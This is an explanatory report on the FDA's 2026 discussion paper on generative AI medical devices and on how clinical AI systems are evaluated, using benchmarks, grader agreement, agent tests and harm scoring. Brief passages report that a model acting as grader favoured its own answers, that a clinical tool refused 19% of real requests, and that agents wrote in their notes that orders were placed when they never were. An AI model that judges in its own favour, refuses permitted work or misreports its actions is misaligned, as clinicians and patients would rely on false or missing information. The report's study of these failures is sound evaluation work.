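The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has proposed a scheme that takes into account the consequences of mistakes in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations about evidence for future applications, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Providers can therefore use it as a guide to the FDA's thinking, but it contains no requirements for them to meet.

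There is little precedent for authorising generative AI devices. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, mentions one possible exception, an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may be why the spokesperson did not count it.

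The FDA's grid ranks functions by how independently they act and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to giving information that directs the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. In the FDA examples listed by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, although both only give information. Among functions that act without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

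Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971. The consequences axis corresponds to severity, and the independence axis to probability, because mistakes are more likely to cause harm when fewer people oversee the system. The match is only partial. Independence affects whether anyone will stop an error, but only tests can show how often the system makes one.

In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. It also notes that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on, and it treats both too little and too much escalation as safety problems. The portal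 assistant therefore belongs in the part of the grid for directive information with severe consequences. If the clinic also let the assistant book visits, booking would be a separate function, more independent but with milder consequences.

### The FDA's proposals for evidence before release

In its paper, the FDA would have manufacturers test the product that people will use, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). For the clinic, that means testing the whole assistant as patients will use it in the portal. Eglovitch reports that the agency is looking beyond its usual methods because of the range of possible inputs. Ordinary device software accepts a limited range, so a manufacturer can test a representative sample, but patients can type anything, and the range may be too large to sample this way.

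The proposed alternative draws on how doctors are examined, who also qualify without seeing every possible case. It begins with benchmarking outside the clinic, and Innolitics lists ten elements the benchmarks could cover.

| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Too little or too much escalation, slow escalation as symptoms change, false reassurance |
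| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and emotional pressure, and no needless refusals |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, a full list of possible causes, no premature conclusion |
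| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, and automation bias (users accepting output without enough checking) |
| Generalisability | Robustness | The same answer across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
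| Agents only | Acting safely with tools | Sound planning, noticing tool errors, a human check before irreversible steps |

MedQA mainly tests the fourth element and, to a lesser extent, the fifth. The clinic would choose elements to suit the intended use and the risk, and recognising danger would come first. Handling numbers would matter even for an assistant that prescribes nothing, because a patient might report a temperature of 40 without giving the unit. The last element would apply only if the assistant booked visits.

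The FDA also suggests that manufacturers set their test methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Whoever judges the answers, whether people or a language model, would be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

Because benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, the FDA adds a second stage, clinical confirmation, which could take five forms:

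- In a retrospective evaluation, the system works on real inputs from the past, such as messages that patients sent before the clinic had an assistant.
- In shadow deployment, or silent running, the system works on live cases while its output stays hidden from those giving care.
- In standardised patient interactions, patient actors (trained people who play patients from a script) use the system.
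- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the system's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
- In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients, let them or their clinicians use the system, and follow what happens. Some such studies assign people to the system or to usual care at random.

Innolitics orders the five by increasing rigour and patient exposure. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, and it asks whether closer monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

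The top step in the order does not make the others unnecessary. A prospective study of 1,000 portal conversations would include only about 50 emergencies, while a search of old messages could find several hundred. Silent running is a particular problem for the portal assistant because patients would not see its questions and so could not answer them. The clinic could run the assistant silently on completed conversations between nurses and patients, but the nurses would already have asked the questions, so the test would leave out much of the assistant's job.

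The FDA has not settled what to compare a device with. The law firm WSGR lists several options from the paper, including a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, and the care a patient would probably get without the device, which may be no care at all. If a clinician uses the output, the test might measure how well the clinician and the system perform together.

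Two gaps matter most to a provider planning its tests now. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not match evidence to regions of the grid, so the clinic can place its assistant on the grid without learning which of the five forms of evidence it needs. Covington expects that formal policy may be months or years away. Lenz's more basic complaint is that acceptance criteria should come from a product's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a system whose outputs vary. The clinic would still have to choose and defend its 2% and 10% itself.

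### Replies to the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care organisations and device companies all commented.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the idea of two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, it argues, manufacturers of similar products could face very different regulatory burdens because of small differences in how they describe them. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants manufacturers to show how well a device performs defined tasks under its intended use, without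 suggesting a general, human-like ability. The dispute is partly about wording, since the FDA also ties its tests to intended use. Still, a label such as "competent in primary care" could easily lead a clinic to use a product for tasks on which nobody had tested it.

The Chamber's other main objection is to treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects points to discuss at a later visit with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. It argues that a tool's risk depends on how its output leads to action, including whether a qualified person checks the output first. This is a fair point about the first kind of tool, but it would not justify treating the portal assistant as lower risk, because patients may act on its urgent advice without anyone checking it.

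*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care professionals and organisations want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. A clinic that buys the portal assistant can't inspect the model or run thousands of tests. But the manufacturer doesn't know how that clinic's patients write or how far away the nearest emergency department is, so some of the testing has to happen locally. A health service that builds its own assistant has to do both the manufacturer's testing and the local testing.

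Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The proposal addresses a weakness in any system that regulates products by their intended use. A general chatbot may give the same advice about chest pain as the portal assistant, but its maker may never have to produce the evidence if it never claims a medical purpose.

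These disagreements predate the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology called for updated pathways. Some lawyers also question the agency's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

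### European and British rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers to specify and justify a level of clinical evidence that suits the device and its intended purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes. The software moves to a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm, and to the highest if they could cause death or irreversible damage. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess any such product in class IIa or above before it is sold. The portal assistant would probably fall into one of the two highest classes.

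Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European directives, also require a clinical evaluation. But they have traditionally placed much stand-alone software in class I, where manufacturers generally declare their own products compliant. The same assistant could therefore need an outside assessment in Dublin but not in London. Neither set of rules sets an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, so the manufacturer would have to justify the 2% in both places.

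## Testing on real records and real requests

The easiest way for the clinic to check its 2% and 10% figures is to run the assistant on messages that patients have already sent. Nobody acts on the output in such a retrospective test, so a mistake can't hurt anyone. Few researchers test models this way. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, only 5% of which used data from the care of real patients.

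### Running a test on past cases

The sample has to match the intended use. The clinic would draw at random from all the past year's messages in which an adult described a new symptom in English. Keeping only the messages that led to a recorded diagnosis would bias the sample by leaving out patients who got better on their own or went elsewhere. Since only about 5% of messages describe an emergency, the clinic could add more emergencies from its files, as long as it reports them separately or weights them back to 5%.

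Every filter also narrows what the results cover. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They excluded follow-up questions and anything not in English, and had a model lightly reword the rest to remove identifying details. Their results therefore cover only opening questions in English, in wording close but not identical to what the doctors typed.

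Testers must give the system each record as it stood when the message arrived. Suppose the man with the cough wrote on 3 March and his doctor replaced lisinopril with losartan on 10 March. Today his record lists losartan, and a note may mention an "ACE inhibitor cough", so a system with access to the current record could copy the answer. Some leaks are harder to spot. The result of a blood sample taken on 2 March may have reached the record on 5 March, after he wrote, so software should filter entries by when staff could first see them, not by the date of the event.

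The clinic then needs a reference standard. It could use the nurse's advice at the time, but the assistant would lose a point whenever it was right and the nurse was wrong. It could use what happened to the patient, but a headache may turn out to be a brain haemorrhage that nobody had reason to suspect at the time. Or two doctors could independently judge the same message and frozen record, with a third to settle disagreements. For the portal assistant, the doctors' judgement is probably the best choice, with outcomes as a check. If several patients whom the doctors called routine were in intensive care the next day, the standard is too lax.

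The clinic should test the configuration it plans to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test of replies to clinicians. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Testing the model alone would have understated the product's score by about 11 points.

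Each case also needs several runs, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the assistant under-triages a particular emergency in one run out of five, a single run will usually miss the problem. Researchers often suppress this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, as Feng and colleagues did for the general models. That makes a study easier to repeat, but if the product runs at a higher temperature, the clinic has to test it at that temperature.

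Software can compare the urgency level the assistant assigns with the one the doctors assigned. The explanation and the warning signs need a grader who doesn't know which system wrote them. To hide the source, the clinic can give all the answers the same layout, shuffle them and mix in the nurses' real replies. Blinding is rarely perfect, since a system's answers have recognisable patterns. Feng and colleagues hid the citations from two-thirds of their graders because the choice of sources might reveal which system wrote an answer.

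### Rubrics, preferences and panels

Clinicians turn a rubric into a score by giving each point a weight. This invented example is for the reply to the man with the cough.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names lisinopril as the likely cause | +7 | Yes |
| Tells him not to stop it before he has a replacement | +5 | Yes |
| Says that swelling of the lips or tongue needs emergency care | +8 | No |
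| Recommends an antibiotic | −6 | No |

The reply earns 12 of the 20 available points, or 60%. If it also recommended an antibiotic, it would drop to 30%.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and GPT-4.1 does the grading. The criteria include accuracy, suitable escalation and following instructions, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The conversations are realistic but mostly hypothetical, so HealthBench tests free-text answers, but not to real requests.

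Rubrics show the reasons for a score, but an answer loses no points for an invented dose if no criterion mentions it, and a long answer has more chances to earn points. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit an advice line for patients better than an assistant for doctors. HealthBench may also be becoming less able to distinguish between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and runs medical benchmarks, excluded it for that reason after a trial with eight models, but kept HealthBench Professional, which corrects for length.

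Graders can compare two answers and pick the better one instead of applying fixed criteria. In Kocaman's CLEVER method, practising doctors compare answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness without knowing which model wrote each one. Doctors wrote 500 new cases for it, so no model could have seen them in training. In the trial, doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o between 45% and 92% more often, depending on which of the three qualities they were judging. At 92%, they would choose the small model about 38 times for every 20 times they chose GPT-4o. On open-ended medical questions, the two models did about equally well.

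John Snow Labs, the company that ran the study, made the small model and one of the other two. Blinding protects against favouritism in the grading, but not in the choice of tasks or of the qualities to judge. The cases are also imitations, so they lack much of the mess of real records. And a preference only compares the answers with each other, so one can win even if both leave out the warning about swelling.

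A panel instead rates each answer on a scale, so an answer can fail even when it beats the alternative. Several clinicians rate the same answer, and averaging their ratings reduces the effect of differences in how strict they are. But this takes a lot of time. If three doctors each spend two minutes per answer on 1,000 answers, they work 100 hours in total, before any repeat runs.

### Covering more than one job

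A rubric for patients' questions can't be used to grade billing codes or discharge notes. MedHELM tries to cover the range of work in health care. It sorts 121 tasks into 22 subcategories within 5 categories, and 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the scheme. Its 37 benchmarks include at least one for every subcategory. Twelve of the 13 new benchmarks use health records, and the team keeps 14 datasets private, partly so that models can't train on them. The scores below are ranges across nine models, all from 2025 or earlier.

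| Category | Example | Scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Planning a treatment | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | Giving care instructions | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | Analysing the literature | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | Scheduling | 0.53–0.63 |

The models' higher scores on writing than on administrative tasks may come partly from more lenient marking, because language models graded most of the notes and messages, while programs checked most of the administrative answers for exact matches. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories also rest on a single benchmark each. A provider can use MedHELM to find a test close to the task its product will do, and should then look at that test's score rather than the average.

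### Whether the graders agree

Graders can score the same answer differently, so researchers have several people grade the same answers and measure how well they agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two graders who give nearly everything a high mark will agree most of the time even if they noticed different things. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In Feng and colleagues' study, pairs of doctors were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time, but kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities they judged and 0.09 for the fifth, how easy an answer is to verify.

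For rubrics, where each criterion is either met or not, HealthBench uses macro-F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that a grader finds with the share of its reported cases that are true. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose a doctor finds that an answer meets 80 of 100 criteria, and a grader marks all 100 as met. They agree 80% of the time, but the grader's F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

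GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians when OpenAI tested it as HealthBench's grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the check and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical models, reports a lower score of 0.672 for physicians' agreement with one another, and 0.698 for agreement between physicians and Gemma-4-31B, a small open model.

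That is a fairly strong argument for model graders, which can mark thousands of answers overnight. But the physicians' grades in this check cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation, and the check doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges those. MedHELM's evidence is even weaker and comes from just 56 answers. Its jury of three models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves (0.47 against 0.43 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is complete agreement). But BERTScore, a program that only measures how similar two texts are, also scored slightly above the clinicians, at 0.44.

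Checking a reply against a doctor's list is easier than writing the reply. Kocaman therefore goes too far in rejecting model graders on the principle that a model good enough to judge medical answers should be used to give them instead. The objection is stronger when the grader has no list and must apply its own standard for a good answer.

Feng and colleagues tested that situation by having three models make the same comparisons as their doctors. The models mostly agreed with the doctors on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Measured against the doctors' ranking, it was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three into a jury gave −0.067, so adding judges did not solve the problem. With only four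 systems to rank, a single swap changes tau considerably, but none of these judges could have replaced the doctors.

Changing the grader can also shift every score. *MeditronFO* compared its grades for one model with OpenAI's published HealthBench results. Its grader scored the model 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria but higher on the full test, so no fixed correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

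A provider that wants to use a model grader should therefore have clinicians grade a random sample of its own product's outputs, plus some outputs known to be dangerous. The grader may agree with the clinicians on tone and completeness but still pass replies that lack the warning about swelling. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, set a fair target for its model grader by using the level of agreement between two separate groups of physicians who graded the same answers.

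### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on an exam, a rubric test and real requests. The exam had 500 MedQA questions and the rubric test had 500 HealthBench items. The same three general models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote.

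The real requests were 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had typed into its internal GPT service during routine care. Twelve US clinicians graded the answers blind, with three grading each answer, on a scale from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. This part of the study also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

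| System | Mean score on real requests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The top three systems scored significantly higher than the bottom three, but differences within each group were not significant. The graders often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of paired grades were within a point of each other. Still, each of the twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Grades this noisy can support a ranking of systems over 100 questions, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular answer was good.

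The general models beat the two clinical tools on all three tests. GPT-5.2 led on HealthBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the real requests by a margin that could be due to chance. The general models' consistent lead counts in favour of exam tests, because MedQA, which costs a few dollars to run, separated the two groups in the same way as 1,800 gradings by clinicians, and the private requests can't have been in anyone's training data.

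This is weak evidence, because only five systems were compared. A random ordering would put the three general models on top one time in ten. MedQA scores also didn't show what a buyer would most want to know about the clinical tools. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real requests, against 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. OpenEvidence's weak point was clarity, where it averaged 2.84, and the researchers attribute its low score more to communication than to knowledge. The clinicians found no significant difference in harmful or invented content, but 100 requests are too few to rule one out.

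The researchers added the requests after the first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), which had only the two public tests and used GPT-4.1 as the sole grader of HealthBench. A peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the test, the grader and one of the leading models being tested. The researchers then added the clinicians and the three-model panel. The reviewer replied that the panel was still grading its own work and that the clinicians' grades should be the main evidence, which seems right.

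Another objection, which is harder to fix, is that the clinical tools offered the researchers no programming interface, so they typed questions into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answers. They also collected some of the clinical tools' answers in autumn 2025 and all the general models' answers in February 2026.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the companies reacted angrily. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate criticised a "limited, non-reproducible sample", and the researchers have published only examples of the 100 requests. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed found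 the real requests the most convincing part of the study.

Feng and colleagues reached the opposite result in a study that appeared the same month. They had 149 doctors compare answers to 620 real questions in the doctors' own specialties. They scored each system by its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Brevity may have lowered GPT-5.5's scores, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

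OpenEvidence ran this survey itself. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among doctors without an account, but it remained. Outside researchers analyzed the results, using methods they had fixed in advance and without knowing which system was which.

The two studies used different model versions, graders and scales, so nobody can say for certain why they disagree. The source of the questions is one likely reason, because general models won on questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT service and OpenEvidence won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. The grading may also matter, since doctors comparing whole answers to 187 HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy by 14.1 points, whereas the model panel using rubrics had favoured the general models.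 A hospital choosing between these products would learn more from testing them on 100 of its own clinicians' questions than from either paper.

### Invented and omitted facts in drafts

A single grade suits a short answer better than a drafted note, which can contain one false sentence among thirty true ones. Graders can instead check each sentence of the draft for support in the transcript or record. "No swelling of the face" is an invention if the doctor never asked about swelling, even if the statement is true. To find omissions, graders check whether each statement in the consultation belonged in the note and, if so, whether it is there.

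Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested clinical notes drafted by a language model in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They work with Tortus, a company that makes an ambient scribe. Doctors used CREOLA, a review tool the team built, to label each error in 450 notes from 18 versions of the drafting system. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

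| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omitted facts | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The percentages look small because they are per sentence, and a note has many sentences. The doctors found about one major invention for every five notes and two major omissions for every three (averages of 0.19 and 0.64 per note). A provider should report errors both per sentence and per note, since clinicians sign whole notes. The averages include some poor versions of the system. By changing prompts and the order of steps, the team got major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people.

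Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A system can avoid omissions by copying everything, which is useless as a summary, or avoid inventing anything by writing only three safe sentences, which leave too much out. The kind of error that best distinguishes products may depend on the document. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two commercial tests, on pathology reports and clinical-trial paperwork, in which penalties for unsupported additions explain most of the difference between the leading models. Checking a note against the transcript also misses any mistake in the transcript itself. If the speech software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", a note with the wrong dose would pass.

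### Agents in a simulated record system

When an agent acts, graders can check what it did as well as what it wrote. Researchers load patients' data into a copy of a record system, give the agent an instruction, and let it search and place orders through the same kind of interface that commercial record systems use. A program then checks the record. If the task was to order losartan, the record must contain an order with the right drug, dose and frequency.

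Scores have risen quickly on MedAgentBench, the 300-task test on which the best model at first completed 69.7% in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, cites a follow-up in which GPT-4.1 completed 91.0%, and 98.0% once it had a memory component. *Cura 1T* (July 2026), the report on a health care model, gives 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best general model. Before its special training, the health care model often chose the right action but sent an order that the system rejected, for instance because a required field was missing. The developers fixed much of this by training the model on made-up examples of the same kinds of order.

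MedAgentBench no longer distinguishes between good agents. Its tasks come from 10 templates, and most need a single step, such as finding one lab value. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent works in a copy of the patient's de-identified record and needs 27 actions on average to search it, reach a decision, place orders and write up the plan. Physicians reviewed every task. A run succeeds only if it passes all of the task's checkpoints, which average between six and seven per task.

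The best of twelve models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single run, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 32%. The scoring is so strict that an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would finish fewer than half the tasks, so GPT-5.5 could have passed most checkpoints and still scored 46%. Its inconsistency is more worrying. It completed only 28% of the tasks on all three runs but about 57% on at least one, so for about 29% of the tasks it succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

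Liu and colleagues also examined the failures of the top two models. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, an agent reached roughly the right plan but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning. When actions failed, it was usually because the agent described the right order in its note but never placed it. A doctor who read only the note would believe that losartan had been ordered for the man with the cough.

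Newer models are still better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* tested 22 of them on five benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, HealthBench Professional and a test of insurance and care-coordination work. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 49.1 out of 100. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth on the benchmarks that tested reasoning but twentieth on those that required action, so the quality of a model's answers may not show how well it will work as an agent.

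### How people respond to the output

All these tests stop once the assistant produces its output. The clinic's records show what patients did after a nurse advised them. If the assistant would have told a patient to stay home when the nurse said to come in, nobody knows whether that patient would have followed the advice, or called back an hour later feeling worse. The old messages also don't contain replies to the questions the assistant would have asked.

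Testing on past cases can't show how clinicians would respond to a model's drafts and suggestions, such as whether they would correct an invented symptom or sign the note with the error in it. Nor can it show whether patients would follow advice. A retrospective test marks the portal assistant correct for sending a patient with chest pain to the emergency department, even if that patient would have stayed home because of the cost. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of the systems in the *Nature Medicine* dispute improves patients' outcomes.

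## Measuring severe errors and how many cases that takes

An accuracy score gives a needless appointment the same weight as a missed heart attack, so to judge the safety of its portal assistant, the clinic has to grade each mistake by the harm it could do. The clinic also has to test enough cases to find the severe mistakes, which are usually rare.

Expected harm combines frequency and severity in one number. For each kind of error, multiply its probability *p* by a severity score *s*, then add the results:

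> Expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

The table applies this to two invented assistants that each handle 1,000 conversations. A mild error scores 1 point, a moderate error 10 and a severe error 100.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 970 | 940 |
| Mild errors | 10 | 50 |
| Moderate errors | 5 | 9 |
| Severe errors | 15 | 1 |
| Expected harm per 1,000 conversations | 1,560 | 240 |

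Assistant A ranks above B on accuracy because it makes half as many errors, but it has 6.5 times the expected harm, nearly all of it from 15 severe errors.

The ranking also depends on the choice of severity scores. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, A would be slightly ahead, at 65 points against 71. A provider should therefore choose the scores before the test and publish the number of errors at each grade, so that readers who disagree with the scores can apply their own.

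### Grading harm and counting omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced NOHARM, a benchmark focused on harm, in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and revised the benchmark in mid-2026. It has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Each case also comes in ten variants, with added details that should not change the answer.

For every case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

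| Rating | Judgement | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out (severe, moderate or mild harm) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither choice counts as harmful |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it (mild, moderate or severe harm) |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it is downgraded to moderate. The models write their advice as free text, and another language model matches it to the list. This grader agreed with physicians (kappa of 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78).

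In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction, the kind of wrong action people usually picture when they worry about medical AI.

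Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had at least one severe error, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Omissions are also harder to notice, because an incomplete plan can look just like a complete one.

The design of the test explains some of that share. In the first version, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but they would have made up 64% if actions had been picked at random. The grader is also strict and often marks an action as missing when the advice only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might add without prompting. Wu and colleagues therefore treat their rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as estimates of how many patients would be harmed.

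An average can also hide where a system leaves things out. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4, with 4 the worst. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of the ten "Golden Hour" scenarios but 4 on one of the "Harm Reduction" scenarios.

Other benchmarks predicted safety on NOHARM at best moderately well. The first version, which tested 31 models, compared its severity-weighted safety score with five other benchmarks. Safety correlated with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions (0.61), and with LMArena, a site where people vote for the reply they prefer (0.64). The LMArena correlation explains only about 41% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA did not correlate significantly with safety, but it did correlate with restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value (0.51).

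The revised version scores models mainly on a weighted mix of completeness and precision, in which mild, moderate and severe harms count 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking, so the weights don't imply that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Several specialised clinical tools beat the leading general models on this score, adding to an unsettled dispute between the makers of the two.

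### Whether safety follows accuracy

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether improving a model's accuracy also improves its safety. It uses RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled each option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A model makes a high-risk error when it chooses a wrong option that could plausibly do so.

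The researchers asked 34 models the same questions and changed only what the models could read. They also measured dangerous overconfidence, meaning a clinically risky wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.80. Confidence is how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. The figures are averages across the 34 models.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
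|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search, but its rate of dangerous overconfidence was 2.3 points higher. A provider that looked only at accuracy would choose the multi-step search and miss the rise in overconfidence. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

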